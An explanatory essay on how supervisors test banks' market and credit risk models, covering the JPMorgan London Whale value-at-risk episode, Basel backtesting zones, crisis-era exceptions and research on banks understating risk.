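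Examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve work year-round at the largest American banks. These resident examiners receive internal risk reports and meet managers regularly, so they can learn about a problem long before a scheduled inspection. But they may also come to see the bank as its managers do. US law tries to limit this risk by barring senior examiners from working for a bank they recently examined until a year after they leave their agency.

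### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model in 2012

JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, had about 65 resident OCC examiners in 2012, when it lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out, made the trades. Other traders nicknamed one of the office's London staff the "London Whale" because his positions were so large. In 2013 the bank's Management Task Force published a report on the losses, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations followed with *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*.

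In January 2012 the office's positions pushed the whole bank over its internal value-at-risk limit, and the bank temporarily raised the limit. At the end of the month its Model Review Group, which validates models, approved a new value-at-risk model for the office. According to the Senate subcommittee, the change halved the office's figure from $132 million to $66 million and ended the breach. The traders had not reduced their risk, and the net face value of their credit portfolio grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March.

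The Task Force found that the man who built the model had never built a value-at-risk model before and had too little support. He worked for the office whose risk the model measured, which pressed for quick approval. The Task Force found some evidence that the reviewers sped up their work in response and may have been more willing to overlook flaws. They accepted limited backtesting and approved the model even though staff had to run it by copying and pasting data between Excel spreadsheets. The office had agreed to automate this but did not finish.

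One spreadsheet also contained an error in its arithmetic. To measure how much a rate had moved, the builder meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates. The spreadsheet divided it by their sum. If a rate rises from 1.0% to 1.1%, the intended calculation gives a move of 9.5%:

0.1 ÷ ((1.0 + 1.1) ÷ 2) = 9.5%

The spreadsheet gave half of that:

0.1 ÷ (1.0 + 1.1) = 4.8%

The Task Force judged that the mistake probably halved the measured volatility and so lowered the value-at-risk. In May the bank returned to its old model, which raised the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

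The Senate subcommittee found that OCC examiners received reports of the breached limits and of the new model but did not follow them up. The bank was also slow to give them information. In late January the office told the OCC that it planned to shrink the portfolio, but then expanded it. After newspapers wrote about the trades in April, the OCC asked questions. The bank reassured it, and the OCC initially regarded the matter as closed. It did not learn how serious the losses were until May.

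A correct model might not have prevented the losses. The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012, many on measures other than value-at-risk. The bank repeatedly tolerated the breaches or raised the limits. But the false figure removed one of the clearest warnings while the traders were still adding to their positions.

The ECB requires validators to confirm that the code matches the documented model, which is meant to catch this kind of spreadsheet error. The Basel Committee now requires supervisors to approve any significant change to a trading model before a bank uses it for its capital requirement, and a change that halves the reported risk would be an obvious one to examine. The quarterly desk tests would probably have come too late, because the office had built most of its position by the end of March.

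## Backtesting and the traffic-light rule

When the Basel Committee let banks use their own models for market risk in 1996, it tied a penalty to backtesting. Its *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* reports that many commenters on the Committee's 1995 proposal had asked for strong incentives for banks to keep improving their models. Banks had to make the first formal backtesting count by the end of 1998.

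An exception is a day when the trading loss exceeds the one-day 99% value-at-risk the bank calculated the evening before. Under the current standard, a day also counts as an exception if the bank cannot produce one of the two figures. Every quarter the bank counts its exceptions over the latest 250 trading days.

### How many exceptions a correct model produces

If a 99% model is correct, each day has a 1% chance of being an exception, and 250 days should produce 2.5 on average. The number in any one year varies by luck. If the days are independent of each other, the chance of exactly k exceptions follows the binomial distribution:

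P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

C(250, k) is the number of ways to pick k days out of 250. The formula gives 0.99^250, or 8.1%, for no exceptions and 250 × 0.01 × 0.99^249, or 20.5%, for one. Adding up these probabilities shows that a correct model has five or more exceptions in 10.8% of years and ten or more in about 0.03%.

The Committee used these probabilities to define three zones, named after traffic lights. The yellow zone, now called amber, begins at five exceptions, the smallest number for which a correct model would have at least a 95% chance of producing that many or fewer (95.88%). The red zone begins at ten exceptions, where that probability reaches 99.99%. The bank's zone determines the multiplier in its market-risk requirement.

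| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Chance with a correct model | Multiplier, 1996 version | Multiplier, current version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Green | 8.1% | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 1 | Green | 20.5% | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | Green | 25.7% | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 3 | Green | 21.5% | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 4 | Green | 13.4% | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | Yellow | 6.7% | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | Yellow | 2.7% | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | Yellow | 1.0% | 3.65 | 1.83 |
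| 8 | Yellow | 0.3% | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | Yellow | 0.1% | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 0.03% | 4.00 | 2.00 |

In the 1996 version, a bank with a ten-day value-at-risk of 100 million needed 300 million of capital in the green zone, 340 million with five exceptions and 400 million with ten. The current multipliers start lower because they apply to an expected shortfall calculated for a period of stress, which is usually a larger figure. The proportional penalty is nearly the same. It adds about 13% to the green-zone requirement at five exceptions and 33% at ten.

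The Committee chose the first step to bring a model that covers losses on 98% of days up to the required 99%, since five exceptions in 250 days is 2%. If losses follow the bell curve, the loss exceeded on 1% of days is about 1.13 times the loss exceeded on 2%, so the multiplier rises from 3 to about 3.4. The Committee acknowledged that the step may be too small if very large losses are more common than the bell curve predicts.

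### Two kinds of error

In any one year, chance can make a correct model fail a test of this kind or a wrong model pass it. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probabilities for models that cover fewer days than they should. (A model covers a day if the loss stays within its value-at-risk.) The last three columns of the next table add calculations for the 1996 multipliers, assuming that losses follow the bell curve and that the supervisor always applies the multiplier.

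| Days the model really covers | Green | Yellow | Red | Value-at-risk, compared with the correct figure | Average multiplier | Capital, compared with a correct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% | 100% | 3.05 | 100% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% | 88% | 3.32 | 96% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% | 81% | 3.63 | 96% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% | 75% | 3.84 | 95% |
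| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% | 71% | 3.94 | 91% |

A model that produces exceptions at twice the intended rate stays in the green zone in 44% of years, and one at three times the intended rate does so in 13%. The second model covers 97% of days instead of 99%, and its value-at-risk is about a fifth too low.

The last column shows that a bank with an understated value-at-risk would still need slightly less capital, on average, than a bank with a correct one. The penalty for five exceptions would offset the error of a 98% model, but such a model often has fewer than five. But a bank with many exceptions may also have to rebuild its model, or may lose permission to use it.

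Moving the boundary reduces one error but increases the other. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject 10.8% of correct models and accept 12.8% of those that cover only 97% of days. If they set the cut-off at seven, they would reject only 1.4% of correct models but accept 37.5% of the 97% models. The Committee concluded that no single cut-off kept both errors low, so it created a middle zone in which the supervisor looks for more evidence.

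More data would help. Over 1,000 days, the same method would start the yellow zone at 15 exceptions, and a 98% model would stay green only about 10% of the time. But a full record would take four years, and by then the bank would probably have changed both its model and its trading. The Committee chose one year as a compromise between having many observations and testing regularly.

### How supervisors judge the causes

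Under the Basel Committee's original rule, the supervisor would normally raise the multiplier for a bank in the yellow zone unless the bank could show that its model was fundamentally sound. The Committee said it did not want to punish banks merely for bad luck. A bank could support its case by explaining each exception and by running separate backtests for different parts of its trading business, which might trace the trouble to a single unit.

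The Committee sorted the possible causes into four groups and suggested a response to each:

- **Basic faults.** The bank may have recorded the positions of a foreign office wrongly, or divided by 250 where it should have divided by 225. The supervisor should apply the higher multiplier and make sure the bank repairs the model. If the faults are severe, the supervisor should consider withdrawing permission.
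- **Imprecision.** The model may simplify some positions too much. All models simplify, but the supervisor should apply the higher multiplier if this one does so more than others.
- **Bad luck or unusual markets.** Prices may have moved further than the past suggested, or moved together in an unexpected way. A higher multiplier is less appropriate here because the bank may have nothing to correct.
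- **Trading during the day.** The bank may have changed its positions after calculating the value-at-risk and lost money on the new ones. The supervisor should still consider a higher multiplier.

The groups are hard to separate. A bank can blame a loss on an unusual market movement whether its model omitted a risk or it understated its risk on purpose. The size of the loss gives some evidence, and the Committee told supervisors to worry more about losses far above the value-at-risk than about those just above it, but the multiplier depends only on the number of exceptions.

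Supervisors have much less discretion in the red zone. Under the 1996 rule, they are to raise the multiplier from three to four automatically and investigate. The Committee allowed one exemption, for a sudden and lasting change in how markets behave, which might cause many exceptions for a single reason. It wanted supervisors to use it only in the most extraordinary circumstances. The current standard is firmer than the 1996 rule about the yellow zone, where supervisors "will impose" a higher requirement.

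### Actual and hypothetical profit and loss

A value-at-risk figure describes the positions a bank holds at the end of the day, assuming they stay the same until the next evening. But traders buy and sell throughout the next day, and the bank earns fees from its customers. Suppose the value-at-risk is 10 million. The positions from the evening before lose 12 million, but the traders make 4 million on new business during the day. The hypothetical loss, calculated as if the positions had not changed, is 12 million and counts as an exception, while the actual loss of 8 million does not.

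Hypothetical results give the cleaner test of the model's calculations. Actual results can reveal that a bank takes much larger risks during the day than its end-of-day positions suggest. The 1996 rule only urged banks to learn to use both. Under the current rule, banks must count exceptions separately for each, use the higher count, and exclude fees and commissions from both sets of results.

The older practice made the test easier to pass. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most of the US and international banks they examined checked their models against results that included fees, commissions and revenue from trading during the day. They showed, using bank data and simulations, that this could lead supervisors to accept faulty models and could significantly reduce capital requirements.

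### Tests for each trading desk

Under the Basel Committee standard, a desk fails its backtest if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. A correct model would average 2.5 exceptions a year at the 99% level and 6.25 at the 97.5% level. Desks with approved models must also account for at least 10% of the bank's market-risk requirement, or the whole bank loses the right to use those models.

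The profit-and-loss attribution test uses two statistics to compare the risk model's daily results with the hypothetical results from the traders' pricing systems over the latest 250 trading days. The Spearman correlation measures how closely the two series agree when each ranks the days from worst to best, with 1 meaning identical rankings. For the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the bank compares the share of days in each series with a result at or below a given amount, and takes the largest gap between the two shares across all amounts. If the risk model shows a loss of at least 5 million on 40 days and the pricing systems show one on 60, the gap at that point is 20 ÷ 250, or 0.08.

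| Zone | Spearman correlation | Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic | Result for the desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Above 0.80, and | below 0.09 | Uses the internal model |
| Amber | Neither green nor red | Neither green nor red | Uses the internal model, with a capital surcharge |
| Red | Below 0.70, or | above 0.12 | Moves to the standardised approach |

A desk that has failed can return to its model only when its attribution results are green and it has met the backtesting limits over the past 12 months.

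The two statistics detect different faults. A risk model that shows exactly half of every profit and loss ranks the days in the right order, so its correlation is 1. But if results follow a bell curve centred on zero, its largest gap is about 0.16, which is in the red zone. A model that shows the right range of results on the wrong days would have a small gap and a low correlation.

The final version of the test also covers simplified valuation, as in the stricter of the two readings that ISDA had complained about. But the Committee now lets banks use the same market data on both sides of the test when the data differ only in provider or time of day, so that a desk does not fail because of that difference.

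The desk tests are nevertheless lenient about models that moderately understate risk. If a model shows only 80% of every profit and loss, the largest gap is about 0.05 on the same bell-curve assumption, which is green. The model's value-at-risk covers about 97% of days, and by the Committee's probabilities it stays within the limit of 12 exceptions in 96% of years. It would almost never reach the other limit. A bank-wide model with the same fault would leave the green zone in about 87% of years. The looser limit for desks is understandable, since a desk that fails loses the use of its model, while a bank in the yellow zone only faces a higher multiplier.

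### What the count leaves out

Capital now depends on expected shortfall, but the backtests measure only how often losses exceed value-at-risk, not by how much. Under the current rule, a bank with a value-at-risk of 10 million that lost 11 million on each of five days would have a multiplier of 1.70, while a bank with the same value-at-risk that lost 500 million on each of four days would keep the minimum of 1.50. The second bank's losses might later raise its expected shortfall, but the backtest would not penalise it for having forecast them so badly.

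*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) notes that an expected shortfall estimate needs a larger sample than a value-at-risk estimate to be equally accurate. Although the Committee sets capital for ten days or more, it tests one-day forecasts because a bank's positions can change so much over ten days that comparing the forecast with the actual result would mean little.

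### Too few exceptions, then too many

Early studies found that banks' value-at-risk figures were usually too high. *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2002) examined daily results from six large US banks, mostly between January 1998 and March 2000. Together the banks had 16 exceptions in 3,640 trading days, against about 36 expected. At four of them, average value-at-risk ranged from 1.6 to more than 3 times the loss they exceeded on 1% of days.

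But 14 of the 16 exceptions came between August and October 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt. Correct models would have produced about four in those three months. In the rest of the period, the banks had two exceptions, when about 33 were expected. The models were too cautious over the whole period but too optimistic in the only months when markets were in turmoil. On exception days, losses exceeded the value-at-risk by an average of about 100% at two banks and more than 300% at another.

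Berkowitz and O'Brien then compared the banks' models with GARCH, a standard statistical method that raises its forecast after large price movements and lowers it after quiet days. They gave it only each bank's past daily profits and losses. It produced 43 exceptions, close to the expected number, and a lower average value-at-risk than the bank's own model at five of the six banks. This reflects poorly on the banks' models, which track thousands of market prices and tens of thousands of positions. In late 1998, however, GARCH did no better than the banks' models at avoiding exceptions. It had 20 in the three months, even though it raised its forecasts much faster.

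Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, found that Canadian banks were even more cautious. They took daily figures from graphs in the six largest banks' annual reports. They expected 74 exceptions in 7,354 trading days and found two.

Part of the explanation is technical. Banks counted fees as trading profit, which reduced their reported losses. Some added up separate value-at-risk figures for different parts of their business, which assumes that every part has its worst day at once. Regulators required this across the main types of risk. A bank may also prefer a high figure to avoid having to explain exceptions to its supervisor. The traffic-light rule doesn't correct any of this, because a bank with no exceptions is in the green zone however poor its forecasts are.

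The financial crisis reversed the pattern at five large US banks that O'Brien and Szerszen studied from the early 2000s through the crisis. Before June 2007, most had almost no exceptions. From then on, losses exceeded value-at-risk on 2.7% to 4% of days at three of the banks, or about 7 to 10 exceptions in a 250-day year. The rates at the other two were about 5% and 10%, or about 12 and 25 exceptions a year. The rates would probably have been higher if the banks had not counted fees and interest in their trading results.

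The models had adapted too slowly. Banks used about three years of past prices on average and took about a month to add new data, so in 2007 their forecasts still depended mostly on calm years. At the two worst-performing banks, value-at-risk stayed within a narrow range despite repeated heavy losses. A GARCH model based on past profits and losses had fewer exceptions, and these did not cluster.

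Averages over a long period can hide all of this. O'Brien and Szerszen found that the share of exceptions over their full sample was not significantly different from 1% at four of the five banks, even though those banks had years of excessive caution followed by a run of exceptions. The binomial calculation behind the traffic-light rule assumes that exceptions are independent, but they tend to cluster.

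Canadian banks did better in the crisis. In a student paper, *Evaluating Value at Risk Models at Canadian Commercial Banks*, Chen and Zheng counted 47 exceptions in 4,340 trading days at five banks, against 43 expected, though results differed between the banks. An article in the trade publication Risk.net, *Exceptions to the rule*, concluded that exceptions had not predicted which banks would fail or get into difficulty. This is not very surprising, since a backtest covers only a bank's trading, and a bank can also fail because of bad loans or a loss of funding.

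### March 2020

When Covid-19 reached Europe and the United States, markets moved even more violently than in 2008. On 12 March 2020, the VIX, an index of expected swings in US share prices, rose by 24.9 points. Its daily rise had exceeded 7 points on only 1% of days in the earlier crisis. In *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, published by the Federal Reserve, Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021) counted 57 exceptions at nine systemically important US banks in the first quarter of 2020. That was 6.3 per bank, while a correct model would have averaged about 0.6.

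The United States still used the 1996 multipliers, and the exceptions would have raised banks' requirements by $3.3 billion if regulators had not intervened. The Federal Reserve and the OCC first let certain banks keep the multiplier they had on 31 December 2019, according to RegReport's *OCC bulletin provides Q&A on COVID impacts on market volatility* (2020). Regulators later excluded all exceptions between 6 and 27 March from the count.

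To see whether the banks' models were at fault, Abboud and colleagues tested several simple models on an equal mix of US shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. The best of them, a GARCH model with daily updates, had six exceptions in the quarter. Two versions of historical simulation had nine each, and a GARCH model with old data had 11. Since even the best model would have landed in the yellow zone, they concluded that the market was the main cause of the exceptions. They also found that banks earned more from trading during the day than they lost on the positions they already held.

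The comparison probably makes the banks look better than they should. Abboud and colleagues acknowledge that banks tend to set value-at-risk too high in normal times, which would have reduced their exceptions in March. The comparison also supports a decision that the Federal Reserve had already made. But because so many banks had exceptions together and every benchmark failed, it is hard to believe that nine separate modelling errors were to blame.

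Other supervisors offered relief in different ways. The Bank of England's *Temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions* (2020) allowed banks to offset the rise in their value-at-risk requirement caused by exceptions against the separate capital they held for risks their models omitted. In its example, a bank must hold 1,000 based on value-at-risk and 400 for omitted risks. Seven exceptions raise the value-at-risk requirement to 1,216.7, so the bank may reduce the capital for omitted risks to 183.3, keeping the total at 1,400. The Bank reviewed the arrangement in August 2020 (*Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach*, 2020).

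In April the ECB allowed euro-area banks to lower the part of the multiplier that supervisors set by judgement. Ganado Advocates' *ECB banking supervision provides temporary relief for capital requirements for market risk* (2020), a law firm's note, explains that this would offset the increase from exceptions and help banks to keep trading with customers. Risk.net's *Rewards for failure* criticised the method because banks with better models could offset the least, since their supervisors had added little or nothing to their multipliers.

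Supervisors had good reason to grant relief, because banks that must find more capital during a crash may sell assets or stop trading, which can make the crash worse. The Basel Committee had also foreseen that nearly all models could fail in such conditions. But wrong models rarely produce exceptions in calm markets, so if supervisors suspend the penalty whenever markets are turbulent, it will seldom apply.

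Risk managers made a similar complaint after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. According to FX Markets' *Fortunes of VAR*, European banks with large Russian derivatives positions faced new exceptions and higher requirements, which their managers considered unfair. Their complaint was weaker than in 2020, because the exceptions were concentrated at banks that had chosen to hold those positions.

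## Whether banks' models understate risk

A model can give a bank a low capital requirement for three reasons. The bank may hold safer assets than its rivals, in which case the rules are working as intended. It may have made a defensible choice of method or data that happens to give a lower figure. Or it may have chosen its methods and data because they gave the lowest figure. Readers cannot tell these cases apart from a published capital ratio alone, but other evidence can help.

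| Reason for the low figure | If several banks assess the same assets | Link with the bank's need for capital | Later losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer assets | The gap disappears | None expected | Low, as forecast |
| Honest difference in method | The gap remains, and about as many banks are too high as too low | None expected | Above forecast at some banks, below it at others |
| Bias towards low figures | The gap remains | Larger gaps at banks that are short of capital | Above forecast more often than below |

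How much banks' risk estimates differ doesn't show whether they are too low on average. Suppose 1% of a group of companies default in an average year. If three banks estimate the rate at 0.5%, 1% and 1.5%, they disagree widely but are right on average. If all three estimate 0.5%, they agree, but each holds about a quarter less capital than it should.

### Running one portfolio through many models

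In an identical-portfolio exercise, supervisors invent a set of trades, or list real borrowers, and ask many banks to assess the risk with their own models. The assets are the same, so the results can differ only because of the banks' methods, their mistakes or their supervisors' rules. The Basel Committee calls such differences "practice-based", a term that covers both honest choices and bias.

The Committee published three reports on the subject in 2013 under the title *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)*. The January and December reports dealt with trading, and the July report dealt with lending.

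For the December report, 17 banks from nine jurisdictions ran their models on 35 invented portfolios of shares, bonds, currencies, commodities and credit, and some also assessed seven more complex ones. For the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation of the capital requirement was 24% to 30% of the average. If the average bank needed 100 million, it was common for another to need 75 million or 125 million for the same positions.

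The Committee then recalculated each bank's value-at-risk using the same length of data, the same treatment of the ten-day period and the same way of picking out the worst 1% of results. This removed about a third of the spread. The rest came from differences in the profits and losses that the banks calculated for the portfolios over past days, which depend on how each bank prices its positions.

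Banks also disagreed about how much losses in different markets offset one another. For the portfolio that combined all the others, banks' reductions for diversification ranged from 60% to 87%. If the separate value-at-risk figures added up to 100 million, one bank would report 40 million for the combined portfolio and another 13 million.

The Basel Committee did not try to say which models were correct. It also argued that some variety is healthy, because banks that all modelled risk the same way could create instability. Its *Analysis of the trading book hypothetical portfolio exercise* (2014) used test portfolios again, this time to assess its proposed new market-risk rules.

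### The same borrowers

For lending, the Basel Committee started with supervisory data on more than 100 large banks. Average risk weights for credit ranged from 11% to 62% among 67 of them. The Committee attributed up to three quarters of the variation to differences in the banks' assets. Under Basel I, in which regulators fixed all the weights, the same banks' averages would still have ranged from 22% to 64%.

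It then asked 32 banks in 13 jurisdictions about a common list of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 large companies. Each bank gave estimates only for borrowers it had lent to, so it probably used most of those figures to calculate its own capital requirement.

The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky the whole group was. Their estimates of loss given default varied most. For many of the governments, the middle half of the estimates covered a range 25 to 35 percentage points wide. A bank that expects to lose 50% in a default needs twice as much capital as one that expects to lose 25%.

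To show the effect on capital, the Committee assumed each bank had a capital ratio of 10% and replaced its risk weights with the group median. The ratio moved by less than one percentage point for 22 of the 32 banks, and by up to two points in either direction for the others. For example, if the median weights raised a bank's risk-weighted assets from 100 million to 125 million, and it had 10 million of capital, its ratio would fall from 10% to 8%.

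These figures rest on the assumption that the borrowers on the list were typical of the governments, banks and companies that each bank lends to. On average, they made up less than 10% of the banks' lending to companies. Most were also borrowers that rarely default, for which banks have the least evidence.

Teams of supervisors visited 12 of the banks to find out why their figures differed. Some outliers had applied estimates based on medium-sized firms to large, financially strong ones. Others had adjusted their estimates by judgement because they had too few defaults to measure. Some banks also gave lower default probabilities to borrowers from their own region, perhaps because the banks knew these borrowers better or were too generous to them. The Committee warned that an outlier was not necessarily wrong, because nobody knew the true level of risk.

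### The European exercises

EU law requires supervisors to assess banks' models every year, and the EBA gives them benchmarks to use. Its latest report, *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (June 2026), covers all 43 EU banking groups with approved market-risk models. The banks entered the same invented positions on 30 January 2025 and calculated the risk of each portfolio.

The EBA measures the spread by ranking the banks' results, taking the figures a quarter and three quarters of the way up, and dividing the gap between them by their sum. The last column of the table gives a pair of figures that would produce each spread.

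| Measure | Dispersion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised approach, main component | 8% | 92 and 108 |
| Value-at-risk | 14% | 86 and 114 |
| Value-at-risk for a period of stress | 27% | 73 and 127 |
| Model of losses from defaults and downgrades | 43% | 57 and 143 |

The spread of banks' value-at-risk estimates was 27% in the 2021 exercise, which the EBA linked to turbulent pandemic markets. It has since halved. Banks' models may have converged, but the EBA also credits clearer instructions, stable portfolios and corrected submissions. Supervisors query unusual prices before the banks calculate the risk, so part of the improvement comes from banks getting better at the exercise.

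Supervisors also judged 39 of the banks individually and found 25 in line with the benchmark, nine below it and five above it. They accepted the bank's explanation in all but two cases, one below the benchmark and one above it. This suggests that serious unexplained understatement is now rare in trading models, although these supervisors work for the authorities that approved the models. Invented portfolios also leave out features specific to a bank's real positions. The EBA will not collect internal-model results for 2026, because it expects most of the banks to move to the standardised approach under the new market-risk rules.

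The results for lending are less reassuring. The EBA (2026) received supervisors' assessments of 87 banks. Supervisors considered almost half of the estimates adequate. In several types of lending, they judged 10% to 13% of estimates unjustifiably low, but they rarely judged more than 5% unjustifiably high.

Honest mistakes should produce about as many overestimates as underestimates, so this imbalance is evidence of bias. It is not conclusive, because supervisors must act on underestimates under EU law and so have a reason to look harder for them. In 49% of their answers, supervisors said they had not used the exercise to identify new underestimates. According to the EBA, they were often already dealing with underestimates in other ways.

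Banks' estimates of default probability have become more alike. In 2015, nearly all banks' average estimates for companies fell within a range 3.5 percentage points wide, and by 2025 the range had narrowed to 2.5 points. Estimates of loss given default show no clear trend. Banks with more collateral should lose less when companies default, but the EBA found that the ratio of loans to collateral explained only 15% of the variation in banks' average estimates for companies.

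### Estimates compared with defaults

Identical portfolios cannot reveal an error that all banks share. For that, researchers have to compare estimates with what happened afterwards.

The EBA found that banks' estimates of default probability at the end of 2024 were, on average, higher than the default rates of the previous ten years in every class of lending it examined. This is the best recent evidence against widespread understatement. But those ten years did not include a crisis like that of 2007–09, and an average can hide individual banks whose estimates are too low. The rules also require banks to add a margin for uncertainty, so a correct estimate should be somewhat higher than the historical rate. Default rates on most loans to households and small firms have risen since 2022, and for some portfolios the estimates have risen more slowly than the default rates.

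The EBA also compared these estimates with the default probabilities that the same banks use in their accounts. If banks gave supervisors lower estimates than they believed and used their real ones in their accounts, the accounting figures should be higher. At the median bank they were lower, at 81% of the regulatory estimate for large companies under the advanced approach and 63% for home loans. The accounting figure was higher in about a quarter of cases. This is weak evidence that banks are honest with supervisors, because accounting estimates follow current conditions, leave out the safety margin that regulators require, and increase a bank's reported profit when they are low.

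Behn, Haselmann and Vig found the opposite in Germany in the years after Basel II took effect there. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022) uses the Bundesbank's register of large loans. German banks moved their portfolios to the internal ratings-based approach in stages, so for several years the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under the standardised approach, and the same company might have borrowed under both. Comparing the two groups of loans separates the effect of the rules from the effect of the recession, which affected both groups.

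In an earlier version of the study, Behn and colleagues reported that the default probabilities banks used for regulatory purposes were 0.5 to 1 percentage point lower than actual default rates. Under the Basel formula, a bank that estimated a loan's default probability at 1% when it was really 2% would need about a fifth less capital for the loan. Loans made under the model-based approach also defaulted more often than those under the standardised approach, although their risk weights were lower.

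The study's most telling finding is that banks charged higher interest rates on loans made under their models, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier than the official estimates implied. The use test, which requires banks to rely on their ratings in their own decisions, should have prevented this mismatch. The published version adds that banks with more to gain understated their risk by more. The study covers one country in the early years of a new system, when a severe recession made almost any forecast look optimistic. Comparing groups of loans reduces this problem but may not remove it, because banks did not choose at random which portfolios to move to the new system first.

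European supervisors have since gathered enough data to test default estimates across many countries. In *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data* (2026), an EBA staff paper, Casellina, Chionsini, Kopp and Riabi use data the EBA collected between 2017 and 2024. They propose a correction to the binomial test, the kind of calculation behind the traffic-light zones. The uncorrected test can reject a sound model after a single recession, when many borrowers default together.

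### Do banks short of capital report lower figures?

If banks' risk estimates differ only because their methods differ, the differences should be unrelated to how badly each bank needs capital. Plosser and Santos tested this in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018) using American syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one company. Each bank makes its own estimate of the borrower's default probability, so Plosser and Santos could compare estimates of the same borrower at the same time.

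Banks with less capital gave lower estimates of default probability than the other members of the syndicate. Plosser and Santos found the same pattern when they followed individual banks over time, so permanent differences in method between banks cannot explain it. Across a portfolio, the gap in default probability was as large as 1 percentage point. They calculated that the gap could raise the capital ratio on a typical loan portfolio by as much as a third, for example from 9% to 12%.

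The effect was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans, where a low estimate saves more capital or is harder to disprove. Weakly capitalised banks' estimates also explained the loans' interest rates less well. However, Plosser and Santos compared each bank's estimates with its partners' and not with later defaults, so their results do not show whose estimates were more accurate. An early version of the paper appeared in 2014, the first year in which US supervisors let large banks use such estimates to set their capital requirements, so for much of the data a low estimate may not yet have saved the bank any capital.

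*The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2014) follows 115 banks in 21 mostly rich countries and finds that risk-weighted assets fell relative to total assets after a supervisor approved a bank's credit models. Basel II was designed to reward better measurement and safer lending, so a fall alone proves little. But the fall was larger at weakly capitalised banks, in countries where the law gave supervisors less power, and where one supervisor oversaw many banks with approved models. Better measurement does not obviously explain that pattern. Whole-bank figures cannot rule out that weak banks also moved into safer loans, so loan-level studies carry more weight.

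In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng studied the value-at-risk figures that large banks published for their trading. They found that a bank had substantially more exceptions in the quarter after its equity fell. The effect was strongest when the whole financial system was under strain and at banks with large trading businesses. They also looked at the fifth exception, where the multiplier jumps and the benefit of a low figure changes abruptly, and found further signs that banks were trying to save capital.

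Models that adjust slowly to market conditions, like those O'Brien and Szerszen found, could produce part of this result without any intent to understate risk. Losses reduce a bank's equity in turbulent markets, which is also when these models' value-at-risk is too low. Slow adjustment does not easily explain the jump at the fifth exception, though. The earlier findings of excessive caution in quiet years are compatible with both slow adjustment and deliberate understatement, because a bank with plenty of capital loses little by reporting a high figure.

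Some research finds much less sign of deliberate understatement. *An analysis of the consistency of banks' internal ratings* (Berg and Koziol, 2017) also used German data and found that most of the disagreement about a borrower was specific to the individual bank and borrower, with little coming from banks whose risk estimates were consistently low or high. Errors specific to a bank and borrower largely cancel out over a big portfolio. This does not contradict the finding of Behn and colleagues, who compared estimates with defaults, since all banks could be underestimating risk by a similar amount.

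### What would make an honest figure pay

A bank gains from a low risk estimate because it can replace shareholders' money with cheaper borrowing. For the 10 billion of company loans in the earlier example, estimating the default probability at 0.5% when it is really 1% cuts required capital by 182 million. If shareholders' money again costs 10 percentage points a year more than borrowing, the bank saves 18.2 million a year.

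Suppose the supervisor has a certain chance each year of discovering the understatement, and the bank then pays a penalty. For a bank that cares only about money, honesty pays if:

chance of discovery in a year × penalty ≥ capital saved × extra cost of shareholders' money

If the supervisor investigates the model once every four years and has an even chance of recognising the fault, the chance of discovery is one in eight. The penalty must then be at least 8 × 18.2 million, or about 146 million.

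A lower capital requirement is worth little to a bank that already holds far more capital than it needs. Each million of capital saved is worth more to a bank close to the minimum, which might otherwise have to sell new shares at a poor price, stop lending or cancel its dividend. The last column of the table assumes that shareholders' money costs such a bank 20 percentage points more than borrowing.

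| Chance of discovery in a year | Penalty needed at an ordinary bank | Penalty needed at a weak bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 36 million | 73 million |
| 1 in 4 | 73 million | 146 million |
| 1 in 8 | 146 million | 291 million |
| 1 in 20 | 364 million | 728 million |

An order to correct the estimate ends the saving but lets the bank keep what it has already gained, so it is not a penalty in this sense. A bank that expects nothing worse is always better off reporting the low figure. If the supervisor instead demands extra capital, the amount would have to be about 730 million to cost the ordinary bank 146 million over two years. That would nearly double the correct requirement of 739 million for these loans.

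Weak banks are also the hardest to punish. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so if the weak bank's shares are worth 200 million, no fine can cost them the 291 million needed to deter it. In *Why 'Basel II' may need a leverage ratio restriction*, Blum (2008) used a formal model to show that when supervisors have limited power to detect or punish dishonest banks, a minimum capital requirement that ignores reported risk may be needed to make them report truthfully. Such a requirement leaves shareholders with more to lose and reduces what they gain by understating risk. The output floor also limits that gain.

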